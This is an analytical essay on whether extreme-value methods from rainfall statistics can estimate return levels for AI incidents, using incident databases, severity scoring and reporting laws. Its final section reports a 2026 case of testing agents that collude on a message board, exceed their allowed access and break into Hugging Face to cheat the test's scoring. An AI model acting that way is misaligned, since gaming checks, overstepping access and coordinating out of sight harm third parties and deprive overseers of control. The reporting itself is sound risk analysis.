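Marra, Amponsah and Papalexiou (2023) give the best reply in *Non-asymptotic Weibull tails explain the statistics of extreme daily precipitation*. They tested whether the yearly maxima in long rain-gauge records from around the world could have come from Weibull tails, and found that this was likely at most stations. According to Serinaldi and colleagues, the fitted curves reproduced the statistics of the yearly maxima even when those maxima were left out of the fit. This test is more relevant than overall goodness of fit because it checks the part of the curve that determines the return level.

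The study also explains why classical fits to daily rain often find power-law tails. Yearly maxima from a Weibull parent eventually follow the light-tailed Gumbel distribution, but about 100 wet days a year are far too few to reach that limit, and a GEV fitted to the maxima has a positive tail index. *Daily precipitation with stretched-exponential tails could explain the statistics of observed annual maxima* (Marra and Papalexiou, 2022) reports that Weibull and generalized Pareto tails described the observations equally well within their uncertainty, but the Weibull covered about seven times as much of the data.

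Serinaldi and colleagues accept the Weibull as a good parent distribution for daily rain and use the result to support their redundancy argument. The result holds at most stations but not all, so it does not rule out the objection by Schmith and colleagues. A rare second process could still affect any single gauge. Hydrologists can check for such a process using thousands of long records, but five years of AI incidents would provide only five yearly maxima for the same test.

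### Five-minute rain in the Alps

The Weibull fails much more visibly for short bursts of rain. *The data-driven extreme value distribution* (Sandbichler and Hell, 2026) studies the heaviest five minutes of each wet day at weather stations in the Austrian Alps, where such bursts cause flash floods. Many of these values are just above the gauge's detection limit of about 0.1 mm, and a few are far larger. A Weibull curve fitted to the whole range fits neither the small values nor the large ones well. At Innsbruck airport, the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions was 0.23 for five-minute rain and 0.05 for daily totals. An ordinary goodness-of-fit test would detect the five-minute misfit.

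Their alternative does not choose a parent distribution in advance. It replaces each observation with a small smooth curve, called a kernel, and adds the curves together to estimate the distribution for each year. It then applies the usual MEV average over $m$ years:

$$\hat\zeta(x)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left[\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i=1}^{n_j}K\!\left(\frac{x-x_{ij}}{h_j}\right)\right]^{n_j}.$$

$K$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and the bandwidth $h_j$ sets how far it spreads each observation. For five-minute rain, Sandbichler and Hell take logarithms of the amounts so that one bandwidth can suit both small and large values.

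The test used 192 ten-year windows from six stations, with windows starting one year apart. The table shows the estimated 100-year level divided by a reference value from the station's full record. The range contains the middle half of the estimates. The daily totals come from a larger set of stations.

| Method | Five-minute rain, median and range | Daily totals, median and range |
|---|---|---|
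| Kernel version | 0.96 (0.88–1.23) | 0.92 (0.74–1.04) |
| GEV | 0.92 (0.76–1.30) | 1.06 (0.80–1.31) |
| MEV with a yearly Weibull | 0.52 (0.45–0.61) | 1.13 (0.88–1.25) |

For five-minute rain, the Weibull version's estimates were too low by about half. The kernel version's estimates differed from the reference by more than 50% in fewer than 2% of windows, compared with about 20% for the GEV. In the middle half of the windows, the kernel and GEV estimates differed much less, so the kernel's main advantage was avoiding very bad estimates. The comparison puts MEV at a disadvantage, because SMEV studies of short rainfalls often fit the Weibull only to the larger events, which leaves out the many values near the detection limit.

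The figures are also less certain than they would be with 192 independent windows, because the windows overlap heavily. Even the longest available span, 41 years, contains only four separate decades per station. A more basic problem is that no observation directly supports the 100-year reference. Sandbichler and Hell rank the yearly maxima and assign each a return period, but their formula gives the largest of 41 maxima a return period of only about 69 years.

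The kernel formula explains why the estimates are so stable. Suppose a ten-year window has one clear largest value. At the 100-year level, the average over the ten years must equal 0.99, so the bracketed term for the year with that value, raised to its power, must equal 0.9. This happens about 1.25 bandwidths above the largest observation. By the same reasoning, the 1,000-year level lies about 2.3 bandwidths above it. With an illustrative bandwidth of 0.2 on the logarithmic scale, the 100-year level would be 1.28 times the largest observation and the 1,000-year level 1.59 times.

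The shape of the kernel therefore determines the estimate beyond the data. This seems acceptable for Alpine rain, for which Sandbichler and Hell report a tail index of about 0.1 to 0.2, but relying on the kernel's shape would be a serious error for heavier tails. The 1,000-year level in the example is 1.24 times the 100-year level, whereas the fitted curve for epidemics rises about 25-fold between those return periods. The method avoids choosing a parametric family, but it provides no information about how severe events become beyond those on record.

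### How many blocks the kernel version can handle

The result depends on the bandwidth, which Sandbichler and Hell choose by minimizing an approximation of the estimator's expected squared error. They prove that, for large $n$, this approximation has a minimum only if

$$m<C\,n^{1+\gamma/2},$$

where $m$ is the number of blocks, $n$ the number of events in each block, and $\gamma$ the tail index, written $\xi$ elsewhere. The constant $C$ depends on the parent distribution and the kernel. The proof covers values of $\gamma$ above $-1/2$.

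The condition arises from a bias that all blocks share. Suppose a year has $n$ events and exactly one exceeds a severity $x$. Without smoothing, the estimated probability that the year's maximum stays below $x$ is $(1-1/n)^n$, or about 0.37, even though the maximum exceeded $x$. The year counts as only 0.63 of an exceedance, so the unsmoothed method underestimates the frequency of rare events by about 37%. Averaging over more years reduces the random error but not this bias. Smoothing offsets the bias by shifting some of the weight to higher severities.

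The approximate error has a minimum with respect to the bandwidth only if its curvature is positive. The variance adds a positive term to the curvature that scales as $n^{1-\gamma/2}$, and the shared bias adds a negative term that scales as $m\,n^{-\gamma}$. The positive term is larger only when $m$ is below a constant multiple of $n^{1+\gamma/2}$. With too many blocks ($m$) and too few events in each ($n$), the approximation gives no usable bandwidth.

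In Sandbichler and Hell's simulations, the number of blocks at which the calculation failed grew as the formula predicted: in proportion to $n$ for normal and exponential data, as $n^{1.25}$ for a Pareto distribution with $\gamma=0.5$, and as $n^{1.5}$ for a Cauchy distribution with $\gamma=1$. They put the rainfall application, with ten years of data and about 150 wet days a year, at least a factor of ten below the limit. When a data set has too many blocks, they split the blocks into smaller groups to choose the bandwidths, but still average the final estimate over all the blocks.

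Sandbichler and Hell present the condition as the boundary within which the method extrapolates reliably, but their proof shows only that the bandwidth calculation has a solution. A heavier tail makes the condition easier to satisfy, even though it makes extrapolation harder. They advise extra caution when $\gamma$ is very large or the sample is small. The proof also assumes that all blocks share one parent distribution, so it does not cover years with different underlying distributions. Their simulations start at 150 events per block, far more than the dozen or so severe incidents that an AI record might contain in a year.

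## AI incident databases: what gets recorded and how severity is scored

Most public knowledge of AI incidents comes from two databases. The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database (AIID), which listed 1,460 incidents in mid-2026. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards at that time (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*). The OECD's entries would supply plenty of ordinary events for MEV if each were one event of known size.

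### What counts as one entry

The AIID defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. Volunteers submit reports, mostly news articles but also court filings, academic papers and social media posts. Human editors group reports of the same event into one entry, although some entries cover several related events. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named people, an average of about 40 each. Most contributors come across an article and send it in, so the yearly count depends partly on how much time a small group of volunteers has. The database has grown since then, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes a classification of 1,600 of its incidents.

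The OECD's process is almost entirely automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news platform scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the groups into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which could plausibly have caused harm) and unrelated news. Another model compares each new summary with the ten most similar entries to determine whether to merge them.

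The monitor collects articles about an event for only four days and is likely to record later articles as a separate event. Mengesha and colleagues point out that coverage often continues for months or years. A single death can therefore produce one entry when it happens, another when the family sues and a third when a newspaper writes about the trend.

### How incidents drop out along the way

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that an incident must pass to reach a public database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. Losses compound across the stages, so if each stage let through 70% of the incidents that reached it, only about 12% of all incidents would reach the database.

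Slow or diffuse harm is the most likely to go undetected. Trout and colleagues note that an AI agent can appear to work normally while producing plausible but wrong results. Even professional monitoring misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

At the attribution stage, someone has to recognize AI as a cause. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalizes residents of certain postcodes. Each applicant sees only a refusal, and the company may replace the model before anyone notices the pattern. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) finds that nobody can tell from a single chatbot conversation whether psychological harm would have happened without the AI. People can also blame AI when it wasn't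 a cause. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a public list of cyberattacks in which the attackers reportedly used AI, rates the AI's involvement as confirmed in only 146 of 289 cases.

Incidents go unrecorded when no usable evidence of them survives. Sidhu and colleagues warn that companies may be unable to monitor everything users give a model, and that investigators may be unable to trace what happened using an AI agent's memory system. Institutions often have no record of harm in unregulated sectors.

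Some incidents may stay out of public records because the people who know about them prefer not to disclose them. Many lawsuits end in private settlements, and governments may suppress terrorism-related cases. Internal records could therefore contain far more incidents than public ones. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, relays a report by the news site Axios of at least tens of thousands of incidents with agents at AI companies, which would be many times the AIID's total. Most of these incidents are not known to have caused harm in the outside world.

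Company filings fill little of this gap. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared incidents with the risks that the companies involved had described to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The filings did not cover the relevant kind of risk for 42% of incidents, even with harms sorted into only seven broad domains. This is indirect evidence, since a company can describe a risk without reporting any incident.

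The list of AI-assisted cyberattacks contains 201 attacks with one independent publisher and 57 with two or more. These counts allow a rough estimate of how many attacks nobody published. Ecologists estimate how many species they have never seen from the number seen once and the number seen twice, and the same formula gives at least $201^2/(2\times57)\approx 350$ unpublished attacks. The estimate assumes that publishers choose cases independently, and it would be too high if security firms avoided writing about attacks that others had already covered.

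Incident databases may miss even published reports. Those based on news favour dramatic events that are reported in English and have vocal victims, and a journalist has to find the case interesting. Definitions of an incident then exclude some of the remaining cases. The AIID accepts a narrowly avoided accident as an incident, the OECD classifies it as a hazard, and the EU's legal definition of a serious incident excludes it. All of these filters favour some severities over others, so the missing incidents can distort the tail of the severity distribution as well as the count, as may have happened in the record of epidemics.

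### One person or a hundred thousand

Mengesha and colleagues show what the entries contain with a case study of chatbots and self-harm. They wanted to estimate how many times US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in a conversation where the chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage them. They used a language model to search the AIID for matching incidents and estimate how many such conversations each entry represented.

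It found two matches for 2024, both individual suicides, and 12 for 2025:

- Six described individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts.
- Three reported safety tests in which researchers had drawn harmful answers out of a chatbot.
- Three were composite accounts: a warning from the American Psychological Association, a statement by OpenAI about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and a review of chatbot characters that appeared to promote harm.

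The estimated harm count for 2025 was between 10,014 and 110,025, compared with two for 2024. The OpenAI statement and the review of chatbot characters account for almost all of the increase. Each summarizes many conversations over a long period, so neither is an event in the sense that extreme value theory requires.

If an analyst treated the 12 entries as ordinary events, these two would determine the tail. If the two share the total equally and each of the other ten counts as one conversation, a power law fitted to all 12 has a tail index of about 1.4 at the low end of the range and 1.8 at the high end, so its tail is at least as heavy as that of the epidemics. Without the two entries, every event has size one and there is no tail to fit. Counting conversations also gives one that preceded a death the same weight as one bad answer to a researcher.

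The OECD monitor has too many entries for each event. It returned 77 matches for 2025, and Mengesha and colleagues found three individual cases after removing composite accounts and duplicates.

Neither database reflects how common the harm is. Combining OpenAI's published figures with data on chatbot use, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that there were about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Conversations in which users sought this kind of support rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from about 60% to 33%. Meanwhile, matching entries increased sixfold in the AIID and almost tenfold in the OECD monitor. The conversation estimates are uncertain because they apply ChatGPT's figures to every other chatbot. Allowing for this, Mengesha and colleagues give only 59% weight to the conclusion that use grew while harm per use fell.

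### How a language model scores severity

The AIID has no measured-loss field that applies to every entry. The nearest substitute is the set of ratings in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to rate each incident. The current scale has 13 categories of harm, including physical, financial and psychological harm, and five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Ten of the categories come from a framework by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* separates tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm, and notes that data on tangible harm are more consistent.

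*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original procedure. In one request, the model summarizes the reports, lists the harms and classifies the incident's risk type and cause. In a second request, it rates the severity of each harm using only the structured list. Mylius separated the two steps because commentary in news reports had led the model to misclassify incidents. The tool stores a short justification for every rating so that people can trace mistakes.

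In early spot checks, Mylius found that roughly 20% of incidents may have had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a more formal test. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents in ten harm categories, giving 100 pairs of severity ratings. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The low figure may partly be a statistical effect, because such measures can be low when most ratings fall in one level, and "negligible" includes every category in which an incident did no reported harm.

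The reviewers then agreed on a final rating for each harm. Several of the eight language models tested matched these ratings at least as closely as the reviewers had matched each other, so these models may be no worse than a second human reviewer. However, the reviewers' agreement of 0.31 is a low standard. The sample covered different types of risk and was too small to test the severe cases, which matter most for return levels.

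Replacing the model can also change old scores. In repeated runs, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same classification 94% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 69% of the time, on average across the tracker's five classification schemes. The MIT team plans to reclassify the full database with an updated model and new instructions, so an analyst comparing years should use scores from a single run.

The tracker rates incidents one at a time, so its scale does not capture harm that builds up over many events. Gomez and colleagues examined the Grok chatbot's production of nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, which reached about 6,700 images an hour. They rated a single image at level 2 or 3 and the whole pattern at 4 or 5. But when they applied the scale's numerical descriptions, the case reached level 3 in several categories and level 4 in none, and the scale has no rule for combining categories.

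### Why the scores cannot be extrapolated

Severity scores are ordinal, so a higher score indicates a worse event but not how much worse. The research group MIT FutureTech published definitions of the five levels for an expert survey, drawing on work by CSET and Mylius. The table shows two of the ten categories.

| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
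| 2, minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4, severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion and above |

An accident that kills 100 people and one that kills 900,000 both score 4, while accidents with 99 and 100 deaths get different scores. A financial loss of $50 billion has no level. The categories also cannot be combined, because Mylius does not claim that a 3 for privacy is as serious as a 3 for physical harm.

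An extreme-value fit uses the distances between observations, and on this scale the distances have no meaning. Squaring every score would keep the incidents in the same order but produce a different tail index. Because no score can exceed 5, the fit would also produce an upper limit that reflects the scale rather than how bad an incident could be. With deaths or dollars, a 100-year level of 300 has a clear meaning even if the largest recorded value is 80, whereas a 100-year level of 5.7 on this scale has no meaning.

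Scores are still useful for ranking. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) built an index for prioritizing AI harms that uses only the order of severities. An analyst can also count how often incidents reach level 4, which gives a return period for that level but no information about higher ones.

Where severity levels are defined by dollar ranges, an analyst can also fit a distribution to the number of losses in each range. The result is very sensitive to wrong ratings. Suppose that in five years 40 incidents cost more than $1 million, and one of them cost more than $100 million. If the tail follows a power law, losses above a given size become 40 times rarer each time that size increases a hundredfold, so a loss above $10 billion has a return period of 200 years. If a second incident had cost more than $100 million but was rated too low, the correct return period would be 50 years.

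If the model rates a tenth of the 39 smaller losses one level too high, the record will contain about five losses above $100 million. The factor then falls from 40 to 8, and the return period for a $10 billion loss drops to 8 years. Errors on this scale would be consistent with Mylius's spot checks. Ratings of financial loss may be more reliable than average, because ratings varied less in categories based on numbers, but four wrong ratings are enough to cause this change.

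### What companies must report by law

Mandatory reports could eventually provide better data. The table combines details from Mengesha and colleagues, Sidhu and colleagues, and Gomez and colleagues.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | With the high-risk rules, December 2027 or August 2028 |
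| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury after theft of or tampering with a model, or after loss of control; a model's deception of its developer that raises catastrophic risk | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | The same events as in California | January 2027 |

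The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the EU's high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Under Article 73, companies have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

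California's catastrophic-risk category covers events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. The final version of New York's law adopts the same definition, though an earlier version set the threshold at 100 people or $1 billion.

Little of this will reach the public. Reports under the two EU articles go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them. Neither state law requires the reports to be published. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required reports specifically about AI incidents.

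Even full access would not be enough for MEV, because California's thresholds leave out nearly all the ordinary events from which the method estimates the tail. Five years without a catastrophe would still be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate as high as 0.6 a year. A lower threshold would help more than full access. Gomez and colleagues point to the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act for financial firms, whose thresholds for computer failures include 100,000 affected clients or losses above 100,000 euros. The law also requires firms to combine related incidents with the same root cause, which amounts to a legal declustering rule.

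### How insurers work around the gaps

Insurers cannot wait for such a record. The incident index that Trout and colleagues built for frontier AI averages four series, each divided by its own 2023 value:

- AIID incidents that involve generative or frontier AI.
- OpenAI's disclosures, which cover notices under EU law, its own content moderation and reports of child abuse material.
- Anthropic's disclosures of banned accounts and reports of child abuse material.
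- Lawsuits about generative or frontier AI, of which 173 date from 2023 to 2025.

The index rose nearly fourfold from 2023 to 2025. It would have risen 2.5-fold (about 59% a year) without OpenAI's data and 5.9-fold (about 144% a year) without the AIID. The choice of sources can therefore change the estimated number of incidents, and any return period based on it, by a factor of more than two. The fall in incidents per unit of use is less sensitive to this choice, since it appears in 44 of the 45 versions that leave out one or two series. The exception leaves out both the AIID and the lawsuits, so it relies only on company disclosures, which have little data for 2023.

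A few manual decisions also affect the count. Trout and colleagues excluded OpenAI's mass removal of shared chat links in 2024 because it made up more than 80% of the moderation actions the company took on its own initiative that year. The removal reflected a policy change, not an increase in harm, so excluding it seems right, but an automatic count would have included it.

The index also mixes harms, near misses, lawsuits and prevented misuse without recording the size of any of them, which is a more basic limitation for estimating return levels. It can suggest how fast the number of events is growing, but it contains no information about the parent distribution of event sizes. Trout and colleagues caution that the trend shows neither the absolute level of risk nor the distribution of losses.

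Another approach borrows the distribution from a similar activity. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, starts with a well-measured process that does not use AI, such as conventional robots in a warehouse, and adds a small probability $\varepsilon$ of an extreme AI failure:

$$F_{\text{AI}}(t)=(1-\varepsilon)\,F_0(t)+\varepsilon\,F_Z(t).$$

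Here $F_0$ is the distribution for the conventional process, and $F_Z$ is a heavy-tailed distribution such as the GPD. Experts first choose $\varepsilon$ and the tail index of $F_Z$, then revise them as AI data arrive. Perrier also suggests a simpler version that starts with the unchanged conventional distribution, refits it to the new data and tests whether it still fits.

Borrowing works well for ordinary failures because a warehouse can soon check the estimates against its own records, but the tail remains a matter of judgment for much longer. Suppose a company has 1,000 failures a year, $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, and the extreme failures follow a GPD with a scale of $1 million. If the ordinary failures are all small, the 100-year loss is about $18 million with a tail index of 0.5 and $98 million with a tail index of 1. Over ten years, the company would have about ten extreme failures, too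 few to tell the two tail indices apart. A goodness-of-fit test would probably miss the extreme failures, as it could miss rare storms in a record of daily rain.

Insurers have sometimes estimated risk well from little data. Trout and colleagues report that early nuclear insurers put the frequency of serious accidents at about one in 400 reactor-years, which proved to be the right order of magnitude, while a government report of the time gave one in 20,000. But reactors changed slowly. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone has been doubling about every four months. A borrowed distribution may therefore be out of date before there is enough evidence to correct it.

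### Which of MEV's inputs exist

MEV requires independent events, a numerical severity for each event, counts that are comparable across years, and labels for the regimes. The table shows what the two databases provide.

| Input | AI Incident Database, with MIT's tracker | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Independent events | Editors combine reports, but some entries cover clusters or general trends | Automatic merging; later coverage can create duplicates |
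| Numerical severity | Five-level scores; amounts only where a report gives them | Harm type and a severity label from a language model |
| Comparable counts | Depend on volunteers and press attention | Depend on the press; new method since November 2024 |
| Regime labels | Type of risk, cause, intent, timing and purpose of the system | Industry, task, degree of autonomy, harm type and country |

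Regime labels are the strongest part of both records. They already let an analyst separate chatbots from systems that act without supervision, and accidents from deliberate misuse, which accounts for about half of the AIID's incidents. But the mix of incidents changes quickly. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the share involving fraud and manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and systems that generate video, voice or images now account for around half of reported incidents. Averages over past years would give too little weight to these newer regimes.

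The counts are much less reliable. *AI Hacking Incidents* lists 5 attacks for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to mid-November, but its own description states that these are counts of published reports. Incidents reported in another database, the Loss of Control Observatory, almost doubled between June and July 2026, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). Changes in either risk or attention could produce such jumps. The OECD says that incidents in its monitor have received more coverage while falling as a share of all AI news. An analyst could correct the counts for how much AI is used if the databases recorded exposure, but neither does.

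The databases leave analysts to decide which events are independent, including whether a group of linked agents causes one event or many. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 raises that question on a large scale. Severity is harder to fill in afterwards. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, list a $25.6 million deepfake fraud next to an AI system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code. An analyst could use the amount given for the fraud, but none is given for the deletion, and only the company knows what it cost. Trout and colleagues include estimated losses among the fields they want in a shared insurance database. OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) proposes 29 criteria that countries could adopt, but a standard form improves return-level estimates only if companies enter amounts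 for small losses as well as large ones.

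## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026: counting a linked event

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hundreds of copies of one model took part and shared what they found. Before using the break-in in an extreme-value estimate, an analyst must decide how many events to count it as.

### What happened and what anyone measured

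OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software, on tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent three researchers to OpenAI's offices for six days to study the agents' messages and transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents made contact on an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could cheat.

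The dates in the table come from the technical report that OpenAI published on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–26 May | During training, agents start leaving one another notes, and some gain internet access they should not have |
| 26 June–4 July | Agents in an earlier ExploitGym run take control of an internal OpenAI service, which then fails |
| 8–13 July | Agents set up a new message board and, from 11 July, compromise parts of Hugging Face |
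| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | Agents gain wide access to OpenAI's own research computers |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and discloses this |

The harm is harder to establish than the dates. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and reports no evidence of tampering with public models. Its log of the attack has more than 17,000 entries. None of these figures measures the loss in dollars, and they are poor substitutes for a dollar figure, since breaching one machine with sensitive records could do more harm than breaching 40 without any. METR's agreement with OpenAI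 excluded the extent of the compromise from the investigation.

California sued OpenAI in November, seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The fine therefore depends on how the court counts violations. Each defendant would owe $2,500 for one violation, or $1.75 million if each of the 700 agents committed one. The court might also count something else, such as misled customers.

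### One incident, two or seven hundred

A hypothetical record shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a database has 20 incidents a year for five years, each costing at least $10,000, and each year's losses follow a power law with a tail index of 0.5. The break-in adds an assumed $7 million in losses in the fifth year. The analyst can enter it as one incident, as 700 incidents of $10,000 each, or as two incidents, with $5 million for the attack on Hugging Face and $2 million for the later attack on OpenAI's computers.

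| How the analyst enters the break-in | Incidents that year | Tail index that year | 100-year loss, yearly fits (MEV) | 100-year loss, one fit for all years (SMEV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 20 | 0.50 | $450,000 | $450,000 |
| One incident | 21 | 0.79 | $1.25 million | $710,000 |
| Two incidents | 22 | 0.98 | $3.8 million | $990,000 |
| 700 incidents | 720 | 0.01 | $400,000 | $18,000 |

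The total damage is the same in the last three rows, but the MEV estimates differ by a factor of more than nine. Counted as one incident, the break-in makes the fifth year's tail much heavier, and that year alone supplies about 90% of the estimated probability of a loss above the 100-year level. Counting the attack on OpenAI's computers separately triples the estimate, because the power-law fit uses the logarithms of the losses relative to the $10,000 threshold, and the logarithms of two large losses add up to more than the logarithm of their combined loss.

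Counting each agent as a separate incident has the opposite effect. The fifth year then has 36 times as many incidents as each of the others, nearly all of them at the threshold. This makes the fitted curve fall so steeply that the worst year on record adds nothing to the estimated risk. The MEV estimate is lower than it would be without the break-in. The SMEV estimate is far too low, because about 30 of the other 100 incidents cost more than its 100-year loss.

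Dividing the cost equally is also arbitrary, since agents used credentials and techniques that others had found. If a database instead copied the full $7 million into every agent's entry, the tail index for that year would be above 6, and the 100-year loss would exceed all the wealth in the world.

### Why copies of one model are not independent

The formula $F(x)^n$ is correct only if the outcome of one event does not change the chances for the others. Suppose each of 700 agents has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing severe harm. If they are independent, the chance that at least one causes harm is about 50%. If they all act alike, the chance is 0.1%, but all 700 would then cause harm together. The expected number of harmful agents is 0.7 in both cases, so a count averaged over many years would not show which case holds.

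The agents in the break-in were close to the second case. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that over 90% quickly joined the attack. If the agents had decided independently, so many would not have joined unless nearly every agent was already inclined to attack an outside company, and the tens of thousands of agents in the test did not generally do so.

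There were two kinds of dependence, and one was a common cause. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. ExploitGym's developers also estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks were impossible to solve as intended. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had such tasks. MEV can accommodate a common cause that lasts all year. If a flaw in a popular model makes every incident in 2026 worse, the parameters for 2026 reflect it, and the incidents can still be independent given those parameters. But OpenAI used this combination of model and test for only part of the year. It was running by 26 June, and OpenAI stopped the test around 20 July, so the combination produced a cluster within the year.

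The other kind was communication, which no choice of yearly parameters can represent. One agent found a way into Hugging Face and another posted a working copy of the method. Hundreds of agents then abandoned other projects to join in. METR's researchers concluded that the group reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The severity was therefore a property of the group, so a parent distribution for individual agents would not be meaningful.

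Communication isn't necessary for the count to mislead. For estimating an average, $n$ observations with a correlation of $\rho$ between every pair are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, 700 agents provide about as much information as ten.

### Where one incident ends

A declustering rule for AI incidents would have to specify what links two occurrences into one incident and when that incident ends. The break-in exposes problems with each of the obvious criteria.

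Merging by model would split the attack on Hugging Face, because about 5% of the agents ran on a public model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It would also count some of the activity on 19 July separately, because agents running on a third model regained access to OpenAI's systems that day with material that earlier agents had left behind. But for a model that millions of people use, the same rule would merge unrelated failures throughout the year.

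If the analyst merges dated episodes that fall close together, the number of incidents depends heavily on the gap allowed between them. A limit of five days groups the events from May to July into four incidents. A ten-day limit gives three, a two-week limit gives two, and a 31-day limit gives one.

Shared cause is a better criterion, and the EU already tells financial firms to combine computer failures with the same root cause. But people can disagree about which cause is the root. OpenAI found that the agents used a different software flaw in July than in June, which would make two incidents if the flaw is the root cause. Someone who blames the impossible tasks, or the practice of testing very persistent models with reduced safeguards, would count one incident.

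The activity on OpenAI's own computers is the hardest part to classify. OpenAI treats it as separate because it "did not contribute to" the compromise of Hugging Face, while the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists it among several "similar attacks". OpenAI's argument shows only that this second attack did not cause the Hugging Face compromise. The two are independent only if the compromise also did not help the second attack, and the leftover material shows that it did help.

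An analyst might count two occurrences as one incident if messages, files or access from one contributed to the other, or if the same unrepaired fault produced both. The incident would end when someone removed the fault and whatever the agents had left behind. If the cause was unknown, the analyst would use a fixed time window. Sharing a model would place occurrences in the same regime, but not in the same incident. The analyst would add up the losses within an incident because an insurer has to pay for all of them, whereas hydrologists keep only the highest peak of a flood.

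Under this definition, the attacks of 8–13 July and 19 July are one incident. The June episode is probably a separate incident, since OpenAI took the compromised service offline and blocked the flaw before testing resumed. The separation is less certain than it looks, because OpenAI had trained the research model while agents were already using message boards. If habits learned in training counted as a link, the incident would extend back to May and forward to every model trained on similar experience. Counting only messages, files and access as links avoids this, but it treats some related incidents as independent.

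The count would probably also differ between the public databases. The AI Incident Database's editors would probably make one entry. The OECD's monitor, with its four-day limit, could have four entries, because news of the break-in came in bursts on 16 July, 21 July, 26 August and 16 November. The first of these entries could not have named OpenAI.

Many smaller events may be missing from the count. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give details of all of them. These would be the ordinary events that MEV needs, and the Hugging Face break-in may be the largest of them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. Such a log would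 need the same definition of an event. OpenAI has already classified incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and the security firm Irregular as separate from the break-in, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, and that decision affects the count.

### A clear loss with an uncertain cause

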